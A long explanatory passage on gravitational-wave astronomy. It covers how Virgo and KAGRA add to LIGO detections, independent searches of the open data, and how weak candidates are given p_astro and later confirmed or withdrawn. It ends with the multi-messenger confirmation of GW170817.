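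LIGO didn't need Virgo to make the detection. The two matched-filter pipelines calculated its significance from LIGO data alone and gave false-alarm rates of 1 in 140,000 years and 1 in 27,000 years. Virgo made more difference to a search that doesn't use merger templates, lowering its false-alarm rate from about 1 in 300 years with LIGO alone to less than 1 in 5,900 years.

### Why a weak detector is better at finding the position

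Weak detectors add little to the combined SNR. For GW170814, the LIGO detectors alone had a combined SNR of

√(14.8² + 9.7²) = 17.7,

and Virgo raised it to only 18.3.

Position depends on arrival times. If a wave reaches two detectors a distance d apart with a delay Δt, the angle α between its source and the line joining the detectors is given by

cos α = cΔt/d.

The delay between a signal's arrival at two detectors places its source on a ring on the sky. For the LIGO pair, the largest possible delay is 10 milliseconds, so a delay of 8 milliseconds gives cos α = 0.8 and a ring about 37° from the line joining the detectors. The source could be anywhere on the ring, although the relative strengths of the signals make some parts more likely than others. A third detector adds a second ring, which crosses the first at no more than two points.

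The third detector doesn't have to be very sensitive. Timing error is roughly inversely proportional to SNR, so Virgo's might be three times Livingston's. But Virgo is almost three times as far from the LIGO detectors as they are from each other, and a given timing error matters less over a longer distance, so the two effects roughly cancel.

With LIGO alone, a rapid analysis placed GW170814 in an area of 1,160 square degrees. Adding Virgo reduced this to 100, a factor of about 12, and a slower analysis with cleaner data and better calibration reduced it to 60. The usual comparison, between 1,160 and 60, therefore includes some improvement that came from the better analysis. The volume of space that might contain the source shrank from 71 million cubic megaparsecs to 2.1 million. Three days later, Virgo helped to locate GW170817 even though the signal in Virgo was very weak.

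Virgo's orientation also made possible a new test of gravitational-wave polarisations, the patterns in which a wave can stretch and squeeze space. General relativity allows two polarisations, both tensor, while other theories allow up to six, including vector and scalar types. The LIGO detectors have nearly parallel arms, so they record almost the same mixture of polarisations and provide little information about which are present. Virgo's arms point in different directions, so it records a different mixture.

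Abbott reports that analysts repeated their fit assuming a purely vector wave and a purely scalar one. The data favoured a purely tensor wave over these alternatives by factors of more than 200 and 1,000, respectively. The test didn't cover mixtures, and it assumed the timing of the wave's cycles predicted by general relativity. Still, two identical detectors with parallel arms could not have distinguished between these types of wave, however sensitive they were.

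### How much does Virgo add to detection?

A weak detector can make a search worse. Fong and colleagues explain that early ranking methods gave an SNR of 8 the same weight in any detector. The weaker detector produced just as many false alarms but found fewer real signals, which is why the searches left out GEO600, a small detector in Germany. GstLAL accounts for each detector's sensitivity, so its developers say that adding a detector never makes a search worse, even if its data come from a random number generator.

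They tested this on two 30-day stretches of old data. In the 2007 data, adding Virgo did not measurably change how much of the universe the search covered. In the 2010 data, when Virgo was more than twice as sensitive, adding it increased the coverage by up to a factor of two. This increase came mainly from extra observing time rather than better timekeeping between the detectors. The two LIGO detectors had run together for only 7.5 days of that stretch, but with Virgo included, at least two detectors were running for 19.6 days.

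Virgo still fills such gaps. *GWTC-5.0* covers 293 days from April 2024 to January 2025, and for 86 of them Virgo was running with just one LIGO detector. But two detectors can confirm a signal only if its source is close enough for the less sensitive one to detect it. A detector's range is the average distance at which it could detect two merging neutron stars. In that period, the range was about 160 megaparsecs at Hanford, 170 at Livingston and 53 at Virgo. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so each LIGO detector could search about 30 times as much space as Virgo. Most of LIGO's detections are therefore too faint for Virgo to confirm, so Virgo helps rule out disturbances shared by the two LIGO sites in the United States mainly for the loudest signals.

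### Virgo and KAGRA in 2026

Part of Virgo's weakness comes from a design choice. Like LIGO, Virgo has extra mirrors that send light back into the interferometer, but in Virgo the optical cavities between these mirrors and the arms are almost unstable. A change of half a watt in laser power can warm the mirrors enough to make the cavities unstable. In O4, staff ran the laser at 17 W, compared with about 60 W at LIGO, after attempts at 31 and 40 W had failed. They also deliberately misaligned one mirror, which raised the range from 40 to about 55 megaparsecs but made the detector less responsive at high frequencies. These problems kept Virgo out of the first part of O4.

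The Virgo Collaboration has decided to replace the cavities with stable ones, which LIGO already uses. It expects a range of 90 to 130 megaparsecs after the first phase of the upgrade. Virgo could then check many more of LIGO's signals, though its design would be more like LIGO's.

KAGRA is the most unusual of the four large detectors. It is underground, in Japan's Kamioka mine, and its sapphire mirrors are cooled to reduce their thermal vibration. It missed the second part of O4 but joined the third, from 11 June to 18 November 2025, with all four main mirrors below 100 kelvin (Ushiba, 2026, *The Status of KAGRA*). Before the restart, LIGO announced that this would be the first time all four detectors collected scientific data together.

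For the next run, IR1, LIGO's *ObsScen timeline* (2026) gives these target ranges:

| Detector | Target range in IR1 (megaparsecs) |
|---|---|
| LIGO | 160–180 |
| Virgo | 50–60 |
| KAGRA | 7–15 |

LIGO plans to run both its detectors throughout, with Virgo and KAGRA joining when they are available. Even with a range of 15 megaparsecs, KAGRA could search only about a thousandth of the volume that LIGO can. A signal as loud as GW250114, which had an SNR of up to 80 in the two LIGO detectors combined, would produce an SNR of only about 5 in KAGRA. For now, KAGRA can help locate an exceptionally loud or nearby source, but it can't check an ordinary detection.

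Unlike Virgo, LIGO-India, now under construction in the state of Maharashtra, will use LIGO's hardware and design. It should therefore eventually be sensitive enough to confirm ordinary detections, and its distant site will help astronomers locate their sources, but the shared design also makes it the detector most likely to have the same design faults as LIGO.

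## Do outsiders find the same events?

LIGO and Virgo search their pooled data with the same pipelines, so an independent check on the analysis has to come from outside the collaborations. The Gravitational Wave Open Science Center (GWOSC) publishes the strain data, and several outside groups have used them to run searches with their own methods. These groups recover the loud official events, disagree about some of the weak ones, and report additional weak events.

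### What GWOSC publishes

The collaborations keep new data private while they check and analyse them. *Open Data from LIGO, Virgo, and KAGRA* (Abac and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest release, from the second part of the O4 run. That part ended in January 2025, and the paper appeared 16 months later. Data from the third part are due in December 2026.

Anyone can download the strain, at 16,384 or 4,096 samples per second. The files show, second by second, whether the data passed the quality checks and whether a hardware injection was running. For O4, GWOSC also offers the versions of the strain that the collaborations searched, so outsiders who use them can rule out different data as the reason for getting a different list of events.

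Outsiders get much less information about the detectors themselves. The strain takes up about 4 terabytes per detector per year, out of several petabytes in total. LIGO records around 200,000 auxiliary channels at each site. It released about 80 across both sites for O3, and 25 for the first two parts of O4. These are the channels it used to subtract noise and flag bad data. GWOSC has published a few more on request. Size is one obvious obstacle to releasing everything. Abac and colleagues also warn that auxiliary data may be uncalibrated or come from broken sensors.

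The release includes the output of iDQ, a program that uses auxiliary channels to estimate how likely a glitch is at each moment. Outsiders can use that estimate, but they have few of the sensor readings needed to check it. Sometimes they would need the missing channels to interpret an event correctly. For example, only an unpublished recording showed that GW070605, the apparent merger in the 2007 data, had been planted.

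### Two series of outside catalogues

Alexander Nitz and colleagues produce the Open Gravitational-wave Catalogs (OGC) using PyCBC, one of the official pipelines, but they have changed how it ranks candidates. According to *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* (2026), a review of the field, their version checks whether a signal's phase, strength and arrival time are consistent across detectors. It also models the noise better and covers a wider range of sources.

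The first catalogue, 1-OGC, contained no events missing from GWTC-1, the official catalogue of the first two runs. The second added GW151205, a merger from December 2015 whose heavier black hole had about 67 solar masses (plausible range 50 to 95). *4-OGC* (2021) extended the series to the end of O3.

The other series comes from Tejaswi Venumadhav, Barak Zackay and others, who wrote their own program, known as the IAS pipeline after the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. In *A New Search Pipeline for Compact Binary Mergers* (2019), they applied it to the first run and found one merger that the official search had not reported.

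In *New binary black hole mergers in the LIGO-Virgo O3a data* (2022), Olsen, Venumadhav and colleagues used an updated version of the pipeline on the first half of O3 and found 42 black hole mergers, ten of them new. The team had widened the range of sources, improved how the pipeline combines data from Hanford and Livingston, and accounted for the fact that some kinds of merger can be detected much farther away than others. A trigger that matches a template for one of these more distantly detectable mergers is more likely to be real, because it could have come from a larger volume of space. The templates in a later search, *New black hole mergers in the LIGO-Virgo O3 data* (2023), also included higher harmonics, which are fainter parts of the wave at other multiples of the orbital frequency.

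### Neural networks

Other groups train neural networks to recognise mergers, using stretches of noise with and without simulated signals. Two such searches, AresGW and Aframe, look for signals directly in the strain. *Searching for binary black hole mergers with deep learning* (Beveridge, McLeod and colleagues, 2025) combines a network with matched filtering. The program first compares the data with 97,802 templates. For each second of data, it takes the ten templates with the highest SNR and passes the rise and fall of their SNRs to the network, which assesses whether the pattern looks like a merger.

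Beveridge and colleagues give the results of all three searches of O3:

| Search | Events found | In the official catalogue | In other outside catalogues | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AresGW | 52 | 39 | 5 | 8 |
| Aframe | 41 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Beveridge and colleagues | 33 | 31 | 1 | 1 |

The networks also missed about half of the 63 official events that Beveridge and colleagues considered within reach of their search. The team had expected this from tests with simulated signals, in which the search did poorly on lighter systems with an SNR below 15. The search missed no loud event in the mass range where it works best.

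Their one new candidate has an estimated probability (p_astro) of only 0.63 of coming from an astronomical source rather than noise. The search accepted candidates with a p_astro of at least 0.5 and a false-alarm rate below two per day. Noise alone could produce about 400 candidates at that rate over the 199 days of data, so the selection depends almost entirely on p_astro.

AresGW's eight new events also need independent support. *New Gravitational Wave Discoveries Enabled by Machine Learning* (2024) suggests retraining the network on each run's noise and adding a way to identify glitches, which could reduce false positives.

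### What became of the added events?

Some of the added events have never been officially confirmed or rejected. GWOSC's list of releases shows that the official catalogue for the first two runs is still GWTC-1, from 2019. It does not include GW151205 or the merger that the IAS pipeline found in the first run, and no later official catalogue has reanalysed those runs.

In GWTC-2.1, the collaborations revised their list for the first half of O3, demoting some events they had earlier counted as significant. Olsen and colleagues' ten mergers were additions to that revised list, which the collaborations have not revised since. GWOSC now displays the results of Olsen and colleagues' search as a "community catalog", in the same format as official events. That makes them easier to study but doesn't mean that LIGO endorses them, and GWOSC warns that some events on its site may be noise. Researchers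 still take them seriously. *GW190711_030756 and GW200114_020818* (2026) interprets two mergers from the IAS catalogue, each between black holes of unequal mass.

An event missing from the official catalogue is more convincing if a second outside group finds it with a different program. Beveridge and colleagues found two extra candidates, one of which had previously appeared only in the IAS search with higher harmonics. But they count just ten candidates from O3 that are missing from the official catalogue and were found by more than one independent search.

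Aframe is now part of the live search. It ran during the second half of O4 and was among the pipelines that identified 23 publicly announced mergers, according to *AI-enabled gravitational-waves searches for binary neutron stars at optimal sensitivity* (2026).

### Why do pipelines disagree about weak events?

A signal's SNR falls in proportion to the distance of its source, and the volume of space grows with the cube of the distance. If mergers are spread evenly through space, the number with an SNR above ρ is therefore proportional to 1/ρ³. Of all signals above an SNR of 8, the share below 9 is

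1 − (8/9)³ ≈ 0.30.

Nearly a third of the detectable signals are thus close to the threshold. A pipeline that could lower its threshold by 5% without letting in more noise would find about 17% more signals, since (1/0.95)³ ≈ 1.17. Small differences in how two pipelines rank candidates can therefore add or remove quite a few events, even when both pipelines work properly.

The estimates for a single event can vary enormously. *Machine Learning to assess astrophysical origin of gravitational waves triggers* (2025) describes a classifier that reassessed triggers from MBTA, another official pipeline. For most events the classifier and MBTA roughly agreed, but not for these three from the second half of O3:

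| Event | MBTA's p_astro | Classifier, version 1 | Classifier, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GW191113_071753 | 0.68 | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| GW191230_180458 | 0.40 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GW200308_173609 | 0.24 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The two versions differ in whether they use a quantity the paper labels ER. This choice alone changed the classification of the first event from a probable glitch to a certain merger. All the estimates started from the same pipeline's triggers, so the templates and the data can't explain the difference. The classifier also gave a probability of 0.92 to a new candidate from April 2019, although the candidate's listed false-alarm rate is about one every 18 days. Accepting such a candidate on the classifier's probability alone would be unwise.

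When pipelines disagree, the pattern of which ones detected a candidate can be used as evidence. *Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0* (2026) trained a classifier on simulated data to use these patterns. Applied to the first part of O4, the classifier gave low confidence to some candidates that had passed the official threshold of 0.5, and higher confidence to others because several pipelines had found them. However, several pipelines can detect the same glitch if it looks enough like a merger. Some candidates came with excess power in the LIGO detectors, and in one case follow-up found that the excess in both detectors was consistent with scattered light.

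### How independent are the outsiders?

Outside searches protect well against some of the errors that LIGO and Virgo might share. If a bug in one official program had created the catalogue, or if analysts had tuned their thresholds to get the events they wanted, a group with its own program should not have found the same mergers. The IAS pipeline is the best evidence because its developers built it separately. OGC is a weaker check because it shares PyCBC's code with the official search. Some outsiders, including Nitz, are also former insiders.

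Even separate programs share some components. Beveridge and colleagues took their templates from GstLAL and modelled their training signals on a set the collaborations had used. The paper on the IAS pipeline cites LIGO's software library. More fundamentally, nearly all these searches compare the data with waveforms calculated from general relativity, or train on such waveforms.

The outside groups also all start from the same strain data. If a disturbance or a planted signal reached both LIGO detectors and looked like a merger, every group would find it, and their agreement would not show where it came from. Outside searches therefore test the analysis much better than the instrument.

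Calibration errors pass to outsiders in the same way. On 25 September 2024, Hanford's strain data were wrong for about two hours, including when the signal from the merger GW240925 arrived. The collaborations corrected the error before releasing the data, and used the signal as an independent check on Hanford's calibration. Outsiders could also use a strong signal to find a fault in the strain data, if they trust the predicted waveform, but a weak signal would not help much.

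### The newest searches

Outside groups have begun searching the O4 data but don't seem to have produced a general catalogue of the run yet. The most recent searches look for unusual sources that the main official searches might miss.

In *Search for Sub-Solar Mass Binaries in the First and Second Part*, Kacanja, Soni and Nitz (2026) looked for pairs in which at least one object is lighter than the Sun. Ordinary stars should not leave behind neutron stars or black holes that light, so finding one would be a major discovery. Very light neutron stars would stretch each other as they spiralled together, which changes the waveform. A search that ignores this could lose up to 78% of the signals from pairs of neutron stars of 0.2 solar masses each. The team used 31 million templates to account for the stretching.

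The team found nothing significant. Noise would produce a candidate as strong as their best one about 0.6 times a year, and a glitch had occurred at Livingston two seconds before that candidate. With only the Hanford data, the candidate's SNR fell from 9.0 to 5.4. Livingston also had bursts of noise that the standard quality checks had not removed. The team discarded times when triggers arrived faster than real sources could plausibly produce them, which they could do without knowing what caused the noise.

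An earlier version of the search covered only the first part of O4. For one type of source, *Search for Sub-Solar Mass Binaries in the First Part* (2026) reports a 1.9-fold improvement over the official O3 search. This was partly because the official search ignored frequencies below 45 Hz.

The newest search, dated 30 October 2026, looked for neutron stars orbiting black holes on elongated paths. Most pairs should have nearly circular orbits by the time LIGO can detect them, so searches normally use templates for circular orbits. Akyüz, Kacanja and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Eccentric Neutron Star–Black Hole Binaries*, included eccentricities of up to 0.28, at which the two objects are about 1.8 times as far apart at their farthest as at their closest. Near that limit, a search with circular templates covers only about a fifth of the volume. Its checks for glitches add to the loss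 by rejecting real signals that fit the templates badly.

The team used 88.6 million templates, about 350 times as many as the official search used for GW150914. They analysed 238 days when both LIGO detectors were running and 163 days with data from only one. They recovered two official events, GW230518 and GW230529, the second from Livingston data alone. Both fitted nearly circular orbits. The next strongest candidate was consistent with noise, which would produce one like it about eight times a year.

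Finding no new events still limits how common such mergers can be. If they occur at a rate R, and the search covered a total of V cubic gigaparsecs times years, it should have found RV of them on average. The chance of finding none is exp(−RV), which falls to 10% when RV = 2.303. For the heaviest systems V was about 0.31, so the upper limit on the rate is

R = 2.303/0.31 ≈ 7.4 per cubic gigaparsec per year.

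The limit is about 57 for the lightest systems, which LIGO can't detect as far away. These limits are up to four times tighter than those from O3.

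## What happens to doubtful candidates?

Members of LIGO and Virgo once argued for 18 months over what to say about the Equinox event. They now publish dozens of weak candidates, each with an estimated probability of being real, and let readers decide which ones to use.

### From a false-alarm rate to a probability

A false-alarm rate doesn't give the probability that a candidate is noise, because that also depends on how common real signals are. Analysts combine the two in p_astro, the probability that a candidate came from an astronomical source:

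p_astro = S / (S + N)

Each pipeline ranks its candidates by strength and quality of fit. S and N are the expected densities of real signals and noise events at a candidate's rank. N covers only noise events of about the same rank, whereas a false-alarm rate counts all noise events ranked at least as high.

Suppose S is 4 per year and N is 1 per year. Then p_astro is 4/5, or 0.8. If an equally strong trigger matches the template for a much rarer source, with S at 0.05 per year, then p_astro is 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05. The noise rate is the same in both cases, and only the assumed rate of real signals differs. *GWTC-3* (2021) explains that this is why a candidate black hole merger and a candidate neutron star merger can have the same false-alarm rate but different probabilities of being real.

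The formula can also be written as odds: p_astro/(1 − p_astro) = S/N. If the assumed merger rate is half the true rate, the odds will also be half what they should be. Early estimates of that rate were very rough. *1-OGC* (2018), the first of the outside catalogues, based its rate on two events, GW150914 and GW151226. A count of two has a statistical uncertainty of about 70%, so a p_astro of 0.5 could as easily have been 0.23 or 0.63.

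Analysts still have to assume how black hole masses are distributed, even though they now have hundreds of events to work from. According to *GWTC-5.0*, GstLAL uses a formula devised for the masses of stars, while the other pipelines use a distribution based on earlier detections. *A New Search Pipeline for Compact Binary Mergers* warns that uncertain rates and "astrophysical prejudice" may dominate the result. This matters most for unusual mergers, because nobody knows how common they are. *Detecting Gravitational Waves With Disparate Detector Responses* points out that N can be uncertain too, because analysts have to extrapolate it for the loudest triggers.

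### How LVT151012 became GW151012

The collaborations first published the weak candidate of 12 October 2015 as LVT151012, where LVT stands for "LIGO–Virgo trigger". LVT151012 and GW150914 were the first candidates to receive a p_astro, according to *A Unified p_astro for Gravitational Waves* (2023).

The collaborations later renamed the candidate LVT151012 to GW151012, using the prefix they had reserved for detections. The data from October 2015 were the same, but the search programs had improved. For example, GstLAL's ranking in the first observing run had not accounted for differences in a signal's arrival time and phase between detectors.

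The standard for publication had also changed. The first official catalogue, GWTC-1, listed every candidate with a false-alarm rate below one per 30 days in at least one of two pipelines. LVT151012's rate had been far below that limit from the start, at one per 2.3 years, so its promotion reflects a more relaxed policy as well as better evidence. The more relaxed policy was reasonable. In 2015 a false claim could have discredited the whole field, but by the time of GWTC-1 nobody's belief in gravitational waves depended on this candidate.

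### Alerts within a minute

Light from a merger may fade quickly, so the collaborations alert astronomers long before they finish checking a candidate. In O3 the alerts went out within a few minutes, according to *Open data from the third observing run* (2023). In O4 the median delay after the merger was about 30 seconds, according to *Windows on the Universe* (2024).

No person could review a candidate in that time, so software does the first stage:

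1. Programs calibrate the strain and send it to the search pipelines, of which five looked for mergers in the second part of O4 (O4b).
2. A pipeline that finds a candidate uploads it to a database called GraceDB. One pipeline, MBTA, typically did this within 21 seconds.
3. Another program, GWCelery, groups the triggers that seem to belong to one event, adds information about the source and publishes the alert.

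An alert includes a map of the source's likely position. It also divides p_astro among the kinds of merger, using methods like the one in *A self-consistent method to estimate the rate of compact binary coalescences* (2019). Astronomers particularly want to know the probability that the source was two neutron stars, because such mergers are much more likely than those of black holes to produce light. During O4 the collaborations added an estimate of the chirp mass and a warning when one object might be lighter than the Sun, as *Low-latency gravitational wave alert infrastructure and new data products for multi-messenger astronomy* (2026) describes. *Low-latency gravitational wave alert products and their performance* (2023) reports that they tested the system before the run on simulated events that arrived much more often than real ones would.

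Most alerts concern weak candidates, with false-alarm rates of up to two per day. If the rate is below one per 30 days, after a correction for the number of searches running, the alert counts as significant and people review it. Software first prepares a report on the data, checking whether the noise was steady, whether the detector was in its normal state, and whether environmental sensors or other auxiliary channels registered anything relevant. Most of these tests have to run at the observatories, because the sensor data are generally available only there. Experts examine the data immediately if a test finds a possible problem, and they review every significant candidate more thoroughly later.

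### Why alerts are withdrawn

In O4b, which lasted from April 2024 to January 2025, the collaborations sent alerts for 1,820 candidates. Of these, 114 were significant, and they withdrew nine of those 114, or about 8%. In O3, 56 alerts were never withdrawn. *The MBTA Pipeline for Detecting Compact Binary Coalescences* (2025) reports fewer retractions in O4 than in O3, thanks to better handling of glitches.

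Three of the nine came from early-warning searches, which look for merging neutron stars before they collide and so use only the early, low-frequency part of the signal. If the signal is real, the ordinary searches should find it more clearly once the merger is complete, but in these three cases they found nothing. The other six had been significant in only one pipeline. When analysts later searched the final data, none of the nine had a false-alarm rate below even two per day, so the decisions to withdraw them look correct.

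A false-alarm rate can be misleading if the noise has changed, as with S191110af, an O3 candidate withdrawn because of glitches at Hanford. It can also be misleading if the pipeline has analysed too little noise of the relevant kind, even when the detector is working normally.

S240422ed, a candidate from 22 April 2024, twelve days into O4b, became less significant as more data arrived. GstLAL initially gave it a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 years. Noise triggers then began to appear with nearly the same SNR and quality of fit, and the estimated rate rose to about one every 35 days, at least a millionfold increase. In the final search, no pipeline gave the candidate a p_astro as high as 0.5.

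The collaborations never retracted S240422ed, so counting retractions understates the number of bad alerts. Of the 105 significant alerts that were not retracted, the final search confirmed 94 with a false-alarm rate below one per year. *GWTC-5.0* names ten of the other eleven. Five of these are still more likely real than not, and five, including S240422ed, are probably noise. Adding the nine retracted alerts gives at least 14 bad alerts out of 114.

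At a threshold of one false alarm per 30 days, noise should produce about ten false alarms in a run of 293 days, and the early-warning searches added some more, so fourteen is not alarming. The alert system as a whole seems to have been about as reliable as its threshold implied, even though its estimate for S240422ed was very wrong.

### What is in the latest catalogue?

GWTC-5.0, published in May 2026, is the latest official catalogue, following GWTC-4.0 from 2025. It contains 390 candidates, including 161 new ones from O4b that all appear to be mergers of two black holes. To be counted, a candidate needs a p_astro of at least 0.5 in at least one pipeline, and analysts must not have rejected it after checking the data. A longer list includes every candidate with a false-alarm rate below two per day. The next catalogue, GWTC-6.0, will cover the last part of O4.

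Because p_astro is a probability, readers can estimate how many entries are false without knowing which ones. A candidate with a p_astro of 0.8 adds 0.2 to the expected number of false entries, so that number is the sum of 1 − p_astro over the list. The first two rows below apply this to the published O4b values, using the highest p_astro that any pipeline gave each candidate. The last row uses the collaborations' own estimate of how many of the weakest candidates are real signals.

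| O4b candidates | Number | Expected real | Expected noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| p_astro at least 0.5, false-alarm rate below one per year | 105 | 104 | 1 |
| p_astro at least 0.5, higher false-alarm rate | 56 | 39 | 17 |
| p_astro below 0.5, false-alarm rate below two per day | 1,725 | 32 | 1,693 |

About 18 of the 161 new entries are therefore probably noise. *GWTC-5.0* states that about 88% of the stronger group is real, but that percentage fits the whole list of 161 much better, since it would imply 19 or 20 false entries, close to the estimate of 18.

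Even 18 may be too low, because taking the highest of several estimates favours the candidate. Only 53 of the 161 reached 0.5 in all four pipelines, and 49 did so in just one. GW250116_015318 is in the stronger group because PyCBC gave it a p_astro above 0.99, but GstLAL gave it 0.11 and MBTA 0.03. The catalogue lists the pipelines' false-alarm rates side by side without correcting for the several chances each candidate had to pass.

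Two candidates with similar false-alarm rates can also have very different probabilities within one pipeline. PyCBC gave GW250109_083206 a p_astro above 0.99 at a false-alarm rate of 1.4 per year, but gave GW240611_214835 a p_astro of only 0.61 at 1.7 per year. PyCBC estimates the signals and noise separately for each combination of detectors. The first candidate appeared only at Hanford, where the noise estimate depends on an extrapolated curve, so its high p_astro deserves some suspicion.

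### Is a graded list better than a claim?

The threshold of 0.5 is the point at which signals and noise are equally common, as Beveridge and colleagues explain. Outside catalogues use it too, according to *A machine learning-enabled search for binary black hole mergers* (2025). But any threshold is a compromise. In O4b this one let in about 18 noise events and left out about 32 real signals. Accepting only candidates with a false-alarm rate below one per year would have removed nearly all the noise, but it would also have left out about 39 more real signals.

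Publishing the whole list lets researchers choose which candidates are certain enough for their work. A physicist testing general relativity needs signals that are certainly real, and can do without the weak ones. The collaborations themselves measured source properties in detail for only 104 of the new candidates. Someone studying the population of black holes needs many events and can tolerate a few false ones, particularly if the analysis accounts for them. *The Chirp-Mass Ladder* (Tiwari, 2026) used 256 events from GWTC-5.0 to look for preferred masses and found a new peak near a chirp mass of 19 solar masses. An astronomer with available telescope time might reasonably follow up a candidate that is probably noise if a real signal would be valuable enough.

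The grades also remove much of the pressure to decide whether a candidate is real, because a number between 0 and 1 can represent the kind of doubt that kept members arguing over the Equinox event.

However, the grades can change with later analysis. GWTC-5.0 corrected an error in GstLAL that had made the published odds for the first part of O4 too low by a factor of about 3.6. That correction alone would raise a p_astro of 0.22 to 0.5, enough to move a rejected candidate into the catalogue. Other changes to GstLAL and PyCBC affected the same list. Anyone who had weighted the events by the old probabilities would have given the doubtful ones too little weight.

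People also check less of the list. The collaborations haven't checked whether the 1,725 weakest candidates were caused by the instruments, yet all of them have names beginning with GW, a prefix that LVT151012 did not at first qualify for. Readers can no longer tell from the name whether anyone thinks the event is real.

People tend to leave out the doubts when they retell the results. EarthSky's *Hundreds of black holes are revealing secrets of the universe* (2026) introduces the catalogue as 390 "possible detections", then refers to the "hundreds of detections now available". This does little harm when the subject is black holes as a population, since most of the entries are real, but it would be a serious mistake for anyone whose argument depended on one weak event.

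A graded list works least well for the first example of something new. To calculate p_astro, analysts need an estimate of how often such signals occur, and they have none for, for example, a merger involving an object lighter than the Sun. They could make the probability high or low by changing the rate they assume. The collaborations would have to argue for the discovery much as they did for GW150914, using the signal's false-alarm rate and evidence that nothing on Earth had caused it.

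## When does another kind of telescope confirm a detection?

Light from the source of a gravitational wave is some of the best evidence that the wave was real, because telescopes share no mirrors, control systems or search programs with LIGO and don't need waveforms calculated from general relativity. But many flashes in the sky have nothing to do with gravitational waves, and some will occur close to a detection by chance.

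The Gamma-ray Burst Monitor on NASA's Fermi satellite recorded both the best-established counterpart to a gravitational-wave detection and one of the most disputed. In 2017 it registered a gamma-ray burst 1.7 seconds after the merger GW170817, and physicists agreed within weeks that the two had the same source. In 2015 it had registered a much weaker signal 0.4 seconds after GW150914, but nobody has been able to confirm that signal.

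### A merger and a burst

Fermi's monitor covers about 70% of the sky at once. At 12:41:06 UTC on 17 August 2017, it triggered on a gamma-ray burst, and its software sent astronomers a notice 14 seconds later. *Multi-messenger Observations of a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017) reports that about six minutes after the notice, a search program registered a merger in the Hanford data, with a merger time of 12:41:04. LIGO and Virgo had never sent a rapid alert based on a single detector, but they reported this one as highly significant because of the gamma-ray burst.

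Livingston had also recorded the wave, but the automatic search missed it there because a glitch overloaded the electronics for a few milliseconds, about 1.1 seconds before the merger. For a quick analysis, analysts zeroed out the data around the glitch. To measure the source's properties, they modelled the glitch as a sum of short wavelets and subtracted it. The rest of the signal, more than a minute long, was unaffected.

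*Gravitational Waves and Gamma-Rays from a Binary Neutron Star Merger* (2017), a joint paper by the LIGO, Virgo, Fermi and INTEGRAL teams, reports a signal-to-noise ratio of 32.4 and a false-alarm rate below one in 80,000 years with both LIGO detectors included. The false-alarm rate did not depend on the gamma rays, so the detection would have stood without them. The two objects had a total mass of about 2.74 solar masses, similar to that of known pairs of neutron stars.

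The European satellite INTEGRAL also detected the burst, using a shield that surrounds one of its instruments and doubles as a gamma-ray detector. The signal-to-noise ratio was only 4.6, too low for the team to have reported the signal by itself. It counted as evidence because Fermi had already established the time of the burst, just as LIGO had established the time for Virgo's weak signal from GW170814.

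### The odds of an accident

The joint paper estimates how often an unrelated burst would have matched the merger as well as this one did. Fermi had triggered on 351 short bursts in 3,324 days, and its detectors are off for 15% of the time, so it detects one about every eight days of operation. The chance of an unrelated burst within 1.74 seconds of the merger, before or after, was therefore

2 × 1.74 s × 351 / (3,324 days × 0.85) = 5.0 × 10⁻⁶.

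The positions also agreed. Fermi's 90% region covered about 1,100 square degrees, and the much smaller region from LIGO and Virgo lay inside it. To find out how often this would happen by chance, the team took Fermi's maps of 164 short bursts, moved and rotated each one at random ten times, and compared them with the gravitational-wave map. About 1% matched at least as well as the real one. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁸, or 5.3 sigma.

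The timing provides most of the evidence that the two signals had a single source. *Coincident detection significance in multimessenger astronomy* (2017) compares the probability of the data if the signals came from one source with the probability if they came from two. The whole sky covers 41,253 square degrees, so the agreement in position favours a single source by a factor of only about 41,253/1,100, or 37.5. Together with the timing, the odds in favour of a single source are more than a million to one. But as *Weak in the Presence of Beauty* points out, the timing alone amounts to 4.4 sigma, short of the usual standard for a discovery.

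A match in position proves little. *Constraining Gamma-Ray Emission Beyond the TOV Limit* (Raj D, 2026) compared black hole mergers from GWTC-5.0 with weak bursts that Fermi had recorded within a day of them. By its measure of overlap, GW170817 and its burst score 93.7%, while a merger and a burst that occurred more than 13 hours apart, and are almost certainly unrelated, score 95.4%.

### The light in NGC 4993

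LIGO and Virgo narrowed the source of GW170817 to 28 square degrees and put it about 40 megaparsecs away. Astronomers could then photograph the galaxies at roughly that distance and look for anything new. The 1M2H team found a bright new source in the galaxy NGC 4993, in an image that the one-metre Swope telescope in Chile took less than 11 hours after the merger. Five other teams photographed it within an hour of that image, before the discovery was public.

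An unrelated supernova was unlikely to be the explanation. Very roughly one massive star explodes each year per 14,000 cubic megaparsecs. The region that LIGO and Virgo had identified, out to 48 megaparsecs, contained only about 300 cubic megaparsecs. The chance of an unrelated supernova appearing there on any given day was therefore about 1 in 17,000.

Astronomers also calculated the distance to the host galaxy, NGC 4993, from the speed at which it is receding, and got 42.9 ± 3.2 megaparsecs. The gravitational wave had given 40 megaparsecs, with a range of 26 to 48. Comparing the two estimates would have revealed a large error in the strain calibration, but not an error of a few percent.

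Each later observation supported a different claim:

- **The fading light** showed that the merger had thrown out matter, and so that at least one of the objects was a neutron star. The wave had revealed the masses but couldn't exclude unusually light black holes. Theorists had predicted that debris from neutron stars would form heavy elements, whose radioactive decay would make it glow as a kilonova. The source behaved as predicted. Its blue light faded within a few days, while its infrared light lasted for weeks.
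- **X-rays and radio waves** showed that fast-moving material was hitting the surrounding gas. The Chandra satellite detected the X-rays after nine days, and the Very Large Array in New Mexico detected the radio waves after 16. Such a delay is natural if a narrow jet points away from the Earth, because its light spreads into our line of sight only as the jet slows. A jet that had stalled inside the debris and pushed out a wide bubble could explain the delay too.
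- **Radio imaging** settled that question. Networks of widely separated radio telescopes showed that the source was still very small after about 200 days and appeared to be moving at around four times the speed of light. This is an illusion that occurs when something moves almost directly towards the observer at nearly the speed of light. A wide bubble would not have looked like that, so a narrow jet had escaped.

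The jet also helped to explain why the burst was so faint. Assuming the burst shone equally in all directions, it released between a hundred and a million times less energy than other short bursts at known distances. An observer looking at a jet from the side would see much less of its light.

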